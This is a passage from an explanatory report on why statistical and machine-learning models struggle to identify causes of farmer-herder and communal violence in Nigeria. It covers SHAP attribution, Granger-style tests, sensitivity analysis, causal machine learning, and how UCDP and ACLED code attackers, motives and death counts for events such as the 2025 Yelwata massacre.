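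Incomplete data on routes would help little. Suppose official records include only half of the contested routes. Out of 100 mixed districts, 40 have a recorded route, 40 have an unrecorded one and 20 have none. The attack rate in the 60 districts without a recorded route is 7.3%. Out of 100 other districts, 90 have no recorded route, and the attack rate in those 90 is 2.9%. An analyst who compared only districts without a recorded route would find that the rate is two and a half times as high in the mixed ones, and could wrongly conclude that land is not the cause.

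Adding every variable that might matter creates a different problem. *Reconceptualizing Conflict Emergence* (Frank 2026) cites a review of 107 variables that researchers have used to explain civil war, only 11 of which gave robust results. When a model contains dozens of overlapping variables, each has little independent variation from which to estimate its effect, and estimates can change sign from one version of the model to the next.

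Frank's own regression covers 164 countries from 1989 to 2023. Conflict deaths in a neighbouring country were associated with fewer deaths at home the next year, although researchers generally expect violence to spread. Four measures of recent and nearby conflict, plus a constant for each country, explained about 78% of the variation in deaths. Adding fifteen more variables, including income, temperature and democracy, raised that share by one percentage point.

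### How a model can hide religious targeting

The error can also run the other way. In the same districts, with the same routes, gunmen might instead choose places because of religion, attacking 10% of mixed districts and 2% of the others, regardless of routes. Since 80% of the districts with a contested route are mixed, and 20% of those without one, the attack rates would be 8.4% where there is a route and 3.6% where there isn't. An analyst who has data on routes but not on religion will blame land for attacks motivated entirely by religion.

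Nigerian forecasters are close to this position with both variables, since they lack good data on cattle routes and on religion.

An analyst with complete data can still misjudge causes by controlling for the wrong variable. In the first version of the example, attacks follow the routes. If the routes in mixed districts are contested because farmers and herders of different faiths have no elders whom both sides trust, then religious division causes the extra 4.8 points of risk, through disputes over land. But a model that includes routes compares mixed districts with others that have the same kind of route. The risk is the same in both, so the model gives religion a weight of zero.

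Religious division would still be a driver in this version, even if the gunmen cared only about pasture and did not target anyone for their religion. The attack rates are the same as in the case where religion had no effect. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out why the routes became contested.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction into shares credited to its inputs. SHAP, the most common method, uses a rule from game theory for splitting winnings among players who earned them together. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and a baseline, usually the model's average prediction.

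In the earlier example, drought makes deadly clashes more likely only where farms have blocked the cattle route. Suppose a model correctly predicts a risk of 8% for districts with both drought and a blocked route, 3% for those with only a blocked route, and 2% for all others. For a district with both, SHAP has to divide the six percentage points above the 2% baseline between the two inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the prediction changes at each step.

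| Order | Points credited to drought | Points credited to blocked route |
|---|---|---|
| Drought first, then route | 0 | 6 |
| Route first, then drought | 5 | 1 |
| Average, the SHAP value | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The shares always add up to the gap, which makes them easy to present. But they don't predict what an intervention would achieve, even if the model is exactly right about cause and effect. Reopening the route would still lower the risk by six points, and normal rain would lower it by five.

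An exact calculation must cover every combination of inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the number as 2^p for p inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Programs therefore test a sample of combinations or use shortcuts for particular types of model, such as decision trees. To rank the inputs, analysts usually average the size of each input's shares over many predictions, ignoring the plus and minus signs.

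In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). In the invented country, the model without routes gives religious mixing a weight of 4.8 points. Half the districts are mixed, so the SHAP value of religious mixing in each of them is 4.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.4 points, which is the difference between the average prediction of 6% and the 8.4% predicted there. This correctly describes how the model reached its prediction, even though religion has no effect on attacks in that example.

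When inputs are correlated, it also matters what the program substitutes for an input it hasn't added yet. Interventional SHAP uses values from the data at large, ignoring any link to the inputs already added. Conditional SHAP uses values typical of places with the same values for those inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, and can otherwise differ a great deal.

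Suppose the analyst now has complete data on routes and fits the correct model, which does not use religion and predicts 2% for districts without a contested route and 10% for districts with one. The prediction for a mixed district with a route is 10%, four percentage points above average.

| Version of SHAP | Points credited to religion | Points credited to route |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 4 |
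| Conditional | 1.2 | 2.8 |

In the conditional version, learning that a district is mixed raises the expected prediction by 2.4 percentage points, from 6% to 8.4%, because most mixed districts have a contested route. If the program adds the route first, religion contributes nothing. Religion is credited with the average of the two contributions, 1.2 points, which is 30% of the credit even though the model doesn't use religion.

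The interventional version avoids this, but it may test the model on combinations that never occur, such as a desert district with the soil moisture of a river delta. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers always state which version they used. A ministry that receives a chart of SHAP values should ask which version was used to produce it.

The share of a prediction that SHAP assigns to each input depends on how the model happened to weight inputs that carry similar information. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes splits credit between two correlated inputs and sometimes gives one a positive share and the other a negative one. If a conflict model has five measures of drought and one of land disputes, drought may look unimportant when an analyst ranks the inputs individually, but important when the analyst adds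 up the shares of all five drought measures.

### Three answers from one dataset

Mittermaier and Gottwick used SHAP to compare two explanations of communal violence in West Africa, one environmental and one about governance. They estimated the probability of communal violence in each half-degree grid cell over three months, a period they chose partly because a lack of rain takes time to cause a water shortage. They took their labels from ACLED because it includes far more incidents in central Nigeria than UCDP, which sets a minimum level of violence and concentrates on organised groups.

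They developed random forests on data from 2012 to 2019 and tested them on 2020, using four groups of variables:

- Population density and night-time lights, a rough measure of local wealth, which every version of the model included.
- Environment, including vegetation, temperature, rainfall, soil moisture, farm production, food insecurity and changes in land cover.
- Governance, including the type of national government, ethnic groups, remoteness, and surveys of trust in local government and traditional leaders.
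- Conflict history in the cell and around it.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Add environment or governance to the basic model, without conflict history | Both improve the forecasts, and environment does better |
| Add either group to a model with conflict history | No real difference |
| Calculate SHAP shares in the model with all four groups | Governance has a significantly larger share than environment |

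The three results are compatible because each measures something different. The first measures how much the variables help predict where violence happens when little else is known, the second whether they improve predictions that already use the record of past violence, and the third how much the finished model relied on them. None of the results estimates how much violence would fall if governance improved or the rains were better. Even so, someone who believes that the environment drives the violence could cite the first, someone who thinks neither explanation matters could cite the second, and someone who blames bad government could cite the third.

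Mittermaier and Gottwick prefer the third comparison and call governance the stronger explanation, at least in the short term. They argue that a model without conflict history represents reality poorly, so its results may not be trustworthy. In their view, putting all the variables in one model moves some of the predictive power from past violence back to the root causes of that violence.

The argument for including past violence in a model is convincing for forecasting but weaker for identifying causes. If corrupt courts led to killings in 2018 and those killings led to revenge in 2020, a model that includes the 2018 deaths will attribute the courts' effect to those deaths. Controlling for past violence can hide a cause, just as controlling for routes hid religious division.

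The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Trust in local government and in traditional leaders had the largest individual shares among the governance variables in early 2020. People may well lose trust in officials who failed to protect them, so low trust could be a result of earlier attacks. The leading environmental variable was the share of farmland lost over the previous five years, and farmers also abandon fields because of violence. SHAP would assign each variable the same share whether it was a cause or a result of violence.

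The comparison also doesn't settle the dispute over whether climate or land causes conflict, because it groups lost farmland under environment and rules about who may use the land under governance. Mittermaier and Gottwick say that such explanations hold only within the model's simplified representation of the world and that users should add qualitative analysis.

### "Primary driver" in the Sahel

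Other forecasters have gone further in describing predictors as causes. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (Attinà, Carammia and Iacus, 2022) starts with more than 700 variables, uses a program to select a separate set for each country, and interprets the selected variables as that country's conflict drivers.

In a footnote, they report that a reviewer noticed they had weighted some news events wrongly, ranking material cooperation as more hostile than verbal cooperation. They replied that this would be a fundamental problem in an explanatory model but not in a forecasting one, because the program keeps only variables that predict well. That is a fair defence of the forecasts, but it means that a badly constructed variable can end up on the list of drivers.

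*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* describes climate stress as a "primary driver" of conflict deaths in Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali. Its evidence is the model's gates, the numbers that multiply each input before the model uses it. Training pushes the gates for unhelpful inputs towards zero. In these three countries, the gates for drought and rainfall were about as large as those for past violence, the largest of which were between 0.18 and 0.29.

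Climate gates were just as large in and around eastern Congo, at about 0.20 to 0.32, but the paper calls climate only an amplifier there because the gates for past violence were larger, at 0.35 to 0.50. The paper therefore calls climate a primary driver in the Sahel partly because past violence helped the model so little there.

One of the influential climate inputs only marks the growing season. Crops are vulnerable to cattle at that time of year, but roads may also be muddy, food stocks low and soldiers slower to arrive, so this input can be a proxy for many things.

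The same model's forecasts for Mexico and Rwanda were most sensitive to how efficiently industry uses water, which few people would consider a cause of the killing there. It would be inconsistent to dismiss that result as a coincidence but accept the drought result because it fits a familiar story. The paper does warn in its conclusion that its findings concern predictive relevance, which readers shouldn't confuse with causal importance.

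### Better prediction as proof of causation

Some researchers test for causation by checking whether a variable improves a forecast. The idea goes back to the economist Clive Granger. If past values of X improve a forecast of Y that already uses past values of Y, then X "Granger-causes" Y. The name is misleading, because the test shows only that past values of X contain information about future values of Y that past values of Y do not.

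Sun, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the Excitation Causality between Climate and Political Violence*, built a neural network on this principle. They studied terrorist attacks in eight countries, including Nigeria, from 2000 to 2019. The model treats the number of attacks on a given day as a random count, with

P(k attacks) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the expected number. If λ is 0.5, the chance of a day without attacks is about 61%. The neural network calculates λ from the average number of attacks over the past 15, 90 and 365 days. A second version also uses the number of floods and droughts and the size of temperature anomalies over the past 6 and 36 months. For each year, Sun and colleagues trained both versions on the previous six years and compared how probable each had made the attacks that followed. If the version with climate data did better, they recognised a causal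 link.

In the invented country, this test would identify religion as a cause of attacks, because adding religion to a model without routes improves its forecasts. The comparison model used by Sun and colleagues contains only past attacks, so any variable correlated with politics, poverty or the strength of an insurgency could pass the test. They link the good years in Nigeria to unusually high temperatures, which they say persisted from 2002 to 2019. An input that stays high that long can help predict anything that grew over the same period, including Boko Haram's insurgency.

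They also explain away the years in which climate data made the forecasts worse. They attribute the worse forecast for Nigeria in 2015 to Boko Haram's pledge of allegiance to Islamic State, and those for India, Britain and the Philippines to the 2008 financial crisis, which they say overrode the link with climate. These events may have mattered, but no result can count against the climate link if a better forecast is treated as evidence for it and a worse one as a sign that something else interfered.

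Their estimates of climate's overall influence (14.7% of attacks in Afghanistan and 4.2% in Colombia) use only the years in which climate data improved the predictions. Random numbers would also improve predictions in some years by luck, so they could produce a positive estimate too.

Mittermaier and Gottwick also caution that a large gain from new variables may mean that the original model was poor, and that better use of data on past violence might have produced the same gain.

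Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, used a more general version of Granger's test and interpreted it more carefully, treating its results as evidence of predictability. They divided Africa into small areas and looked for neighbours where violence in one helped predict violence in the other. They then used these links to group incidents into 5,659 chains of related violence.

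They then described each chain using 22 datasets on climate, the economy, population, infrastructure and geography, and sorted the chains into three types: major unrest in densely populated areas, local conflicts, and small sporadic ones. Knowing a conflict's type didn't help predict how many people would die or how long it would last, and sometimes made the predictions worse.

Climate and poverty may still affect the size of conflicts despite this failure to predict it. Kushwaha and colleagues conclude only that common datasets are of limited use for prediction. Their method reduces each variable to low, middle or high before grouping the conflicts, which could easily hide a real effect. Because every case is a place where violence had already broken out, the result provides little evidence about what starts it.

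### Experiments and causal diagrams

In an experiment, researchers assign a treatment at random. On average, this makes θ, the association between the treatment and a missing cause, zero for every missing cause, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers can't assign droughts or religions at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which chance or an accident of nature approximates random assignment. Year-to-year changes in rainfall are the best example in this field.

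Natural experiments are harder to find for land and religion. Land laws change rarely and for political reasons, and people aren't randomly assigned a religion. Frank adds that experimental designs are poorly suited to studying many interacting causes, which communal violence probably has.

Governments could create better evidence about land. Suppose a Nigerian state plans to mark and protect 100 contested cattle routes but has money for only 50 this year. If officials chose the 50 by lot, they could fairly estimate the effect of protection by comparing attacks along the protected and unprotected routes. The main assumption is that protecting one route doesn't affect attacks along another. If herders or gunmen moved to the unprotected routes, the comparison would overstate the programme's benefit.

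Without an experiment, researchers have to decide which variables to control for, and a causal diagram makes that decision explicit. They draw an arrow from each cause to its effects and then follow the paths between the factor they are studying and the violence.

Suppose colonial settlement policy made some districts religiously mixed and also put farms across their cattle routes. The diagram then has arrows from settlement policy to both religion and routes, and from routes to attacks. Researchers should control for routes in this case, because routes would otherwise bias estimates of the effect of religion. If religious division instead makes the routes contested, the arrow runs from religion to routes, and controlling for routes would remove the effect researchers want to measure.

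A diagram can also show when controlling for a variable creates a false association. Suppose a government puts police posts wherever there is religious tension or a contested route, and the two are otherwise unrelated. Any district that has a post but no contested route must have religious tension. An analyst who studies only districts with posts will therefore find that tension is more common where no route is contested, and may take this as evidence that the two are competing explanations.

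The arrows in a causal diagram are assumptions that come from history, fieldwork and argument. Data can sometimes contradict a diagram, but several diagrams usually fit the same data. Interviews like those behind Benjaminsen and Ba's work in Mali can help a statistician choose between them by establishing whether a route was blocked before the communities turned against each other.

### How strong a missing cause would have to be

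Researchers can never be sure that they have controlled for everything, but they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a missing cause would have to be to overturn their result. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (Wainstein and Hazlett, 2025) demonstrates the method with a study of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan, where government forces and the Janjaweed militia killed an estimated 200,000 people. The study examines how being injured or otherwise directly harmed affected people's attitudes to peace. This is an effect of violence, but the method would work equally well for its causes.

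The study compares people of the same sex from the same village. Bombs dropped from aircraft were not precisely aimed, and the militia mostly wanted to empty whole villages, so who was hurt within a village depended largely on chance. The study controls for sex because the militia singled out women for sexual violence. Of the 807 people in the data, 339 had suffered direct harm. Their support for peace was 0.096 higher on the study's scale than that of comparable people who had not been directly harmed.

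Something unmeasured might still have affected both harm and attitudes. The share of the estimate that it would remove is

√(a × b / (1 − b)) ÷ √(r / (1 − r))

where a is the share of the remaining variation in attitudes that the missing cause explains, b is the share of the variation in harm that it explains, and r is the share of the remaining variation in attitudes that harm explains. Here r is 0.023.

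Wainstein and Hazlett choose plausible values for a and b by using sex as a benchmark, since it strongly influenced attitudes and was likely to affect harm. A missing cause as strong as sex would have a = 0.121 and b = 0.010, and would reduce the estimate by about 23%, to 0.074. A missing cause that explained equal shares of the variation in attitudes and harm would have to explain 14.2% of each to reduce the estimate to zero.

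The result is less secure with another method, which matches each harmed person with a similar unharmed one and gives an estimate of 0.078. That estimate would fall to 0.048, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, if the analysis omitted a cause as strongly linked to attitudes as sex and age together, and twice as strongly linked to harm.

The Darfur study depends on a good argument that attackers didn't choose individuals within a village. A similar study of which villages gunmen attack in Plateau State would start from a weaker position, because gunmen who raid one village and pass by another have usually made a choice. Researchers could still ask whether a cause left out of the analysis would have to be stronger than, say, distance from a cattle route to explain away an apparent effect of religion.

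They would also need to do the calculation at the right level. If every village in a state has the same land law, a missing cause that varies only between states can't explain differences between villages in the same state. Strezhnev shows that the usual method doesn't account for this, which makes results look more fragile than they are. In one study of how county-level exposure to rising seas affects people's attitudes to climate policy, correcting this raised the required strength of a missing cause from 7.4% to 12.7%.

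For comparisons of risk, researchers often use the E-value. If one group's risk is RR times the other's, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the invented country, mixed districts had 2.33 times the attack rate of other districts, which gives an E-value of 4.1. To explain away this difference, a missing cause would have to be about 4.1 times as common in mixed districts and make attacks about 4.1 times as likely, though one figure could be lower if the other were high enough. Contested routes are 4 times as common in mixed districts and make attacks 5 times as likely, which is enough.

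An E-value of 4.1 might have persuaded an analyst who didn't know about the routes. Sensitivity analysis shows how strong a missing cause must be to explain away a result, but people with local knowledge have to judge whether such a cause exists. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that data alone can't refute the assumption that omitted-variable bias is zero.

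### Causal machine learning

Causal machine learning uses flexible prediction models within a calculation designed to estimate an effect. Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) compare the results directly with SHAP in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*. They study food crises, with conflict as one possible cause, using data from districts in 80 countries between 2007 and 2024.

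They estimated effects with a "doubly robust" method. In its standard form, it averages the following quantity over all cases:

m₁ − m₀ + D(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − D)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

Y is 1 if there was a food crisis and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if the district had a shock, such as a sudden rise in fighting. One model predicts the chance of a crisis with the shock (m₁) and without it (m₀), given everything else known about the district. Another predicts the chance of the shock (e). The first part of the formula is the predicted effect, and the rest corrects it using the first model's errors on real cases. The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer in large samples if either model is right.

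| Input | Importance in the forecast, by SHAP | Effect of a shock on the chance of a food crisis three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Food price level | Highest of all | None detected |
| INFORM Risk Index, a national risk score | Second highest | Not identified |
| Number of people displaced by conflict | Highest of the conflict inputs | Not identified |
| Rainfall deficit | Highest of the climate inputs | +1.9 percentage points |
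| Conflict events, ACLED data | Among the lowest | +1.7 points |
| Conflict events, UCDP data | Among the lowest | +4.9 points |

The inputs that helped most in ranking places by risk mostly had no measurable effect. A donor who used the SHAP ranking to decide what to fix would have put outbreaks of fighting near the bottom. Part of the estimated effect of fighting could come from the labels, since the experts who classify food crises may consider news of fighting.

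The method still assumes that no important cause is missing. The E-values were only about 1.2 to 1.4 with one set of crisis labels and 1.5 to 2.0 with the other. A missing cause that made both the shock and the crisis 1.4 times as likely could explain away the effects in the first set. Such a cause is plausible in countries at war, where a collapsing local government, for example, could lead to both fighting and hunger.

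The method also needs similar places with and without the shock. Like Burke and colleagues, Machefer and colleagues use fixed effects to compare each district with itself over time. The INFORM index barely changes from year to year, and the number of displaced people is a national figure, so the method couldn't identify the effect of either, which could be large, small or zero. Because Machefer and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of several of these background conditions, they go too far when they conclude that sudden shocks drive acute food crises more than the conditions do.

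A similar analysis of attacks in Nigeria would have the same limitation. The method could produce an estimate for drought, because rainfall changes every month, but probably not for religion or land law, which change slowly, or for blocked cattle routes, which nobody records monthly. The results would probably show an effect for climate and list land and religion as "not identified", and a hurried reader could conclude that climate was the cause.

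## What the incident records can say about motive

Every model described so far learns from records of past violence. The coders who compile those records rarely know why an attack happened, but they still have to name the attackers and choose a category for the violence. Readers can easily mistake either label for an explanation of the attack.

### One attack in Benue State

On the night of 13 June 2025, gunmen attacked Yelwata, a farming village on a federal highway less than an hour's drive from Makurdi, the capital of Benue State. They shot villagers and burned families in their homes. According to HumAngle's *Massacres in Border Communities Ignite New Terror Wave in Benue State*, many of the dead had fled violence elsewhere, and no group claimed responsibility.

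People described the attackers in different ways. In Dawn's report, the governor's spokesman called them armed bandits, while a resident blamed Fulani herdsmen. Human Rights Watch's *Nigeria prioritize security amid rising violence in Benue State* (2025) refers to unidentified assailants with suspected ties to herder communities. *Hundreds confirmed dead in militia attack in Benue State* (2025), from the Christian advocacy group CSW, calls them a Fulani militia and terrorists. A survivor told HumAngle that he heard the attackers speaking Fulfulde, the Fulani language, which is evidence of their identity but not of their motive.

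Accounts of the motive varied just as much. President Bola Tinubu spoke of reprisals and called for talks between the warring parties. According to OPB's *‘We are being driven from the land.’* (2025), a herders' association said that two herders had been killed two weeks earlier, but farming communities denied that the two sides were trading attacks. The state governor called the violence planned terrorism, and a senior traditional ruler accused armed criminals of taking over farmers' land. In a ReliefWeb notice published within a week, the EU's humanitarian office attributed the attack to tensions over land, food and water, made worse by ethnic and religious divisions.

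CSW also reported that the gunmen first went to a mission where more than 400 displaced people were living, and that soldiers drove them back. The gunmen may have chosen the mission because it was Christian, or because so many people were sleeping there.

Neither UCDP nor ACLED has a column for motive. In wars against a government, UCDP's coders record whether the sides say they are fighting over territory or over who governs. But Högbladh (2026) warns in the *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* that this stated aim "says nothing about why the parties are fighting". UCDP does not require a stated aim for communal fighting or attacks on civilians.

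ACLED's coders write a short summary of each event, which can include a motive, and can enter a victim's ethnic or religious identity in a secondary column. If that column is blank, religion may have played no part, or the reporter may not have asked about it.

### Naming the attackers

An ACLED coder who accepts that the gunmen were Fulani can enter "Fulani Ethnic Militia (Nigeria)". ACLED classes this group as an identity militia, and it calls violence by such militias communal violence. A coder who is unsure can enter "Unidentified Armed Group (Nigeria)", which ACLED normally classes as a political militia because politicians can use anonymous gunmen without taking the blame. ACLED acknowledges that some groups are unidentified only because the reporting is poor. Communal violence can therefore be recorded as political violence because the coder was unsure who attacked a village. ACLED's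 *Africa Overview* (2025) attributes the surge in deaths in Benue in June 2025 partly to communal violence.

ACLED uses the name "Fulani Ethnic Militia" to mean only that members join through a shared identity, not that they belong to one organisation or fight for an ethnic cause. It says that such a group may not represent the wider community. UCDP also calls one side "Fulani", although it describes loosely organised bands. In 2025 it recorded 388 deaths in fighting between Fulani and Tiv, 118 between Fulani and Birom, and 78 between Fulani and Irigwe. These totals don't show that one group killed 584 people, since they can include deaths on both sides and the bands may have no connection with one another.

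UCDP names many north-western gangs after their leaders. For example, it attributes the August 2025 mosque massacre in Katsina to "Forces of Barbaru". Many gunmen in the north-west are also Fulani, so similar raids can look like ethnic conflict in Benue and banditry in Katsina.

Trends in these labels also depend on how often sources identify attackers. Suppose Fulani gunmen carry out 100 attacks in each of two years, and sources identify them in 40 attacks in the first year and 60 in the second. Recorded attacks by Fulani militias will rise by 50% although the actual number hasn't changed. This is a practical problem in Benue, where most of the violence against civilians recorded by ACLED involves either Fulani militias or unidentified armed groups, according to *Benue*, a report by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA).

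### Choosing a type of violence

UCDP records the Yelwata attack as part of a non-state conflict between Fulani and Tiv. Its one-sided category covers attacks on civilians only when the attacker is a government or a group with an announced name. UCDP can include attackers without such a name only as one side of a conflict in which both sides have used force in a connected series of incidents. Without such a series, it would have to leave the massacre out.

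As a result, someone looking for massacres under one-sided violence will find the mosque attack but not Yelwata, although gunmen killed unarmed people in both. UCDP's category for Yelwata also resembles the president's account of warring parties, which several people who spoke to HumAngle rejected. One asked how an attack on sleeping people by strangers could be a communal clash. The category doesn't settle that argument, because UCDP chooses it partly by whether the attackers had a name.

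ACLED would normally classify an attack like the one on Yelwata as violence against civilians. But if its coders treat the killings as part of a battle between gunmen and police, they add the villagers' deaths to the battle's total and don't mark the event as targeting civilians. The authorities said police responded quickly and killed some of the attackers, while media reports described little or no resistance. The classification could therefore depend on which account the coders use.

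Coders can also find it hard to decide who was a civilian. UCDP's definition covers unarmed people who are not active members of the security forces, a militia or an opposition group, and it excludes politicians. A farmer who guards the village at night with a shotgun may not meet this definition, even if his neighbours consider him a civilian. When coders can't establish a victim's status, they put the death in a separate column. In a non-state conflict, UCDP reserves the civilian column for bystanders killed in the fighting, which poorly describes families whom gunmen burned in their homes.

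### Counting the dead

On 15 June, *Benue herders kill scores in two-day rampage* (Charles, 2025) reported a police count of 45 deaths and a community leader's count of 200. Human Rights Watch cited a count of 59 from the governor and one of more than 100 from media reports based on lists of victims. HumAngle later reported 151 deaths according to the state government and more than 200 according to community leaders.

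UCDP can preserve some of this disagreement because it publishes low, best and high estimates. ACLED publishes only one figure, which is the lowest estimate until a more reliable one appears, so its count could have started at 45 and risen later. The two organisations also assign different numbers to the same vague words.

| | UCDP | ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed to record an event | At least one, in a conflict or campaign that reaches 25 in some year | None |
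| Kidnapping without a death | Left out | Included |
| Massacre by an unnamed group | Included only as part of a two-sided conflict | Included |
| Conflicting death counts | Low, best and high estimates | Lowest figure until a better one appears |
| "Dozens" killed | 24 | 12 |
| "Hundreds" killed | 200 | 100 |

Neither method is clearly better. ACLED's use of the lowest figure protects against exaggeration, but that figure can come from officials who want to play down a massacre. UCDP's best estimate requires a judgement about which source to trust, and the public data don't show how coders interpreted vague words.

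A forecasting model can then use the coded attack as a label. Because VIEWS now forecasts only state-based deaths, the Yelwata attack adds nothing to the total it is meant to predict for that part of Benue. The attack could still have influenced the 2022 version's forecasts as an input, because that version used the time since each type of violence. CAST predicts the number of incidents, so a massacre of 150 people can count the same as the beating of one farmer.

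### Two maps of Nigeria

UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths in a year excludes many small feuds. If a feud between two villages kills 12 people a year for a decade, 120 people will die without the conflict entering UCDP's data. ACLED would include every reported attack.

The rule on stated aims has a larger effect on the map. Soldiers and bandits often fight in the north-west, but UCDP leaves these clashes out of its final data because the bandits have no clearly stated political dispute with the government. Maps of state-based conflict therefore show the insurgency in Borno but not the fighting with bandits. Yet *Armed bandits in Nigeria* (2024), a joint report by ACLED and the organised crime research group GI-TOC, found that bandits reportedly killed more civilians in the north-west between 2018 and 2023 than the two main jihadist groups did in the north-east.

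A model trained only on state-based deaths will underestimate the danger in the north-west, and its errors could also affect research on causes. If most of the places that count as violent are in the dry north-east, the data will exaggerate the link between dryness and violence in Nigeria as a whole.

UCDP includes bandits' attacks on civilians if it can identify the gang. A group enters the annual data on one-sided violence only if UCDP's best estimate of the deaths it caused is at least 25, and attacks by uncertain perpetrators count only toward the high estimate. A gang that certainly killed 20 villagers and probably killed another 30 would not appear in the annual data, because its best estimate would be 20 and its high estimate 50.

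ACLED covers much more of Benue's violence. EUAA found 271 incidents of violence against civilians, 106 battles and 18 riots in ACLED's data for the state between January 2024 and August 2025. Guma, the district where Yelwata is, was not among the five with the most incidents. A map of incidents would therefore draw attention away from Yelwata, the site of the state's best-known massacre.

Counts that assign a cause differ even more. Nigeria Watch, a research project at the University of Ibadan, counted 376 deaths in Benue in 2024 from violence between farmers and herders. HumAngle cites an Amnesty International estimate of 6,896 deaths in attacks in the state between 2024 and May 2025, and the EU's notice attributes a similar total to the same type of attack. Adjusted for the longer period, the second figure is about 13 times the first. The two figures can't both be reasonable counts of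 deaths from farmer-herder violence, but the Amnesty figure may cover many other attacks. EUAA's *Sources on security incidents and fatalities* warns against directly comparing Nigeria Watch's figures with ACLED's, because their methods differ.

Researchers can add further interpretation when they use the data. *Who, what, and where* (Bara and Schumann, 2025) presents a program that assigns deaths recorded by UCDP to civil wars. It uses links between the armed groups where possible, and otherwise the location of the violence. This helps estimate how many people die in and around a war, but a killing over pasture in an insurgency's territory could be counted in the insurgency's total.

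### Changes in the coding rules

A graph of recorded violence can rise or fall because coders have changed their rules. ACLED's *Definitions of Political Violence* (2015) required a group to have a political purpose or motivation. The current codebook also covers force with "distinct political effects", and organised crime when it threatens safety, security or control of territory. Coders can now include a bandit raid without deciding whether the bandits had a political aim. If they haven't applied the wider definition equally to earlier years, some of the recorded growth in banditry comes from the change in definition.

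ACLED has also changed labels. A data dictionary for ACLED lists group type 4 as "identity militias" but still calls it "communal militia" in its codes for who fought whom. Renaming a category may change how readers explain the attacks in it, even though the number of attacks stays the same. According to Petri and Bainbridge, ACLED also ended a project that recorded religious affiliation in selected countries. A later fall in recorded religious attacks in those countries could simply reflect the loss of that information.

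UCDP has interpreted vague death counts the same way since 2010, but warns that it may have interpreted earlier reports differently. This matters for Nigeria because Boko Haram's insurgency began in 2009. UCDP publishes numbered versions of its data, so researchers can identify which one they used. ACLED continuously revises past events and no longer issues formal versions, so researchers need to keep dated copies if others are to check their work.

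### Attacks that nobody reports

Nils Weidmann compared news-based records of the war in Afghanistan with the US military's incident records. Mittermaier and colleagues cite this work as evidence that errors in recorded locations and death counts are small enough for monthly forecasts on a 55 km grid. Unreported attacks are a harder problem, because nobody knows how many there are or how they differ from reported ones.

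Communication technology can affect which attacks are recorded. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016), Weidmann found that Afghan violence was more likely to reach the news in places with mobile phone coverage, which made phones appear more strongly linked to violence than they were. In *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* (2017), Croicu and Kreutz found that communication technology had only a very small effect on reporting in Africa. They judged reporting by how precisely sources dated each event, so their test could reveal little about attacks that never reached the data.

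News organisations also report what they consider newsworthy, a problem that *Known Unknowns* (Dietrich and Eck, 2020) examines. UCDP searches English-language news worldwide for words such as "kill" and "massacre", then adds local sources. For Nigeria, these include the newspapers Punch, Vanguard and Premium Times, along with HumAngle and Nigeria Watch. UCDP also searches harder when a conflict is just below the 25-death threshold, so a feud with 22 known deaths gets more attention than one with eight.

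Yelwata was easy to report because many people died in a village on a major road. A local security analyst told HumAngle that most of Benue's almost daily attacks don't make the news because fewer people die. The killing of two herders in remote pasture is even less likely to attract a reporter. If the data include an attack on a village but omit the earlier killing of herders that prompted it, the attack will look unprovoked. Omitting earlier attacks on farmers would likewise make farmers' reprisals look unprovoked.

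A forecasting model can't correct this bias by itself. Suppose two districts each have an attack in 30% of months, but reporters cover 90% of the attacks in the district with a main road and 40% in the other. The labels will show violence in 27% of months in the first district and 12% in the second. A model trained on them will rate the first district more than twice as dangerous, and will appear accurate because its developers test it against equally incomplete labels. Past violence is also the model's most useful input, so the missing attacks distort its inputs as well as its labels.

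If a government then sends soldiers to the first district, journalists may follow them and report even more of the violence there. The next version of the model would rate the district as more dangerous because of the extra reporting, even if violence had not increased.

### Language models as coders

Researchers are training language models to extract event data from text. UCDP uses software to find and filter reports, but human coders still make every change to its data. A language model could read many more local reports, including those in languages that few coders know, but it could also repeat errors in the human labels used to train it.

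*acled ie actors* is a public dataset that pairs descriptions of events with ACLED's labels for the actors. Some labels leave out information that is in the descriptions, and a model trained on these pairs would learn to leave it out too. In one description, "suspected" Batwa militiamen killed at least 12 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but the label is "Batwa Ethnic Militia", which omits the doubt. Another description involves pipeline vandals in Nigeria, and the label is "Unidentified Armed Group". This omits the only clue to their motive, which was probably to steal oil.

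An average accuracy score can hide errors that depend on who the attackers are. Suppose herders and farmers each carry out 500 attacks on civilians, and a program recognises 95% of the herders' attacks but only 85% of the farmers'. Its average accuracy would be 90%, but it would record 475 attacks by herders and 425 by farmers, even though both groups carried out the same number.

Developers can test whether a group's name affects how a program classifies violence by changing only that name in a report, for example from Fulani to Tiv. They should also check whether the program adds a motive that the report doesn't mention. A program trained on many articles about religious violence in Nigeria might label any attack by Fulani gunmen on a Christian village as religiously motivated. If its output became training data for a forecasting model, those labels could look like independent evidence.

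### Better evidence of motive

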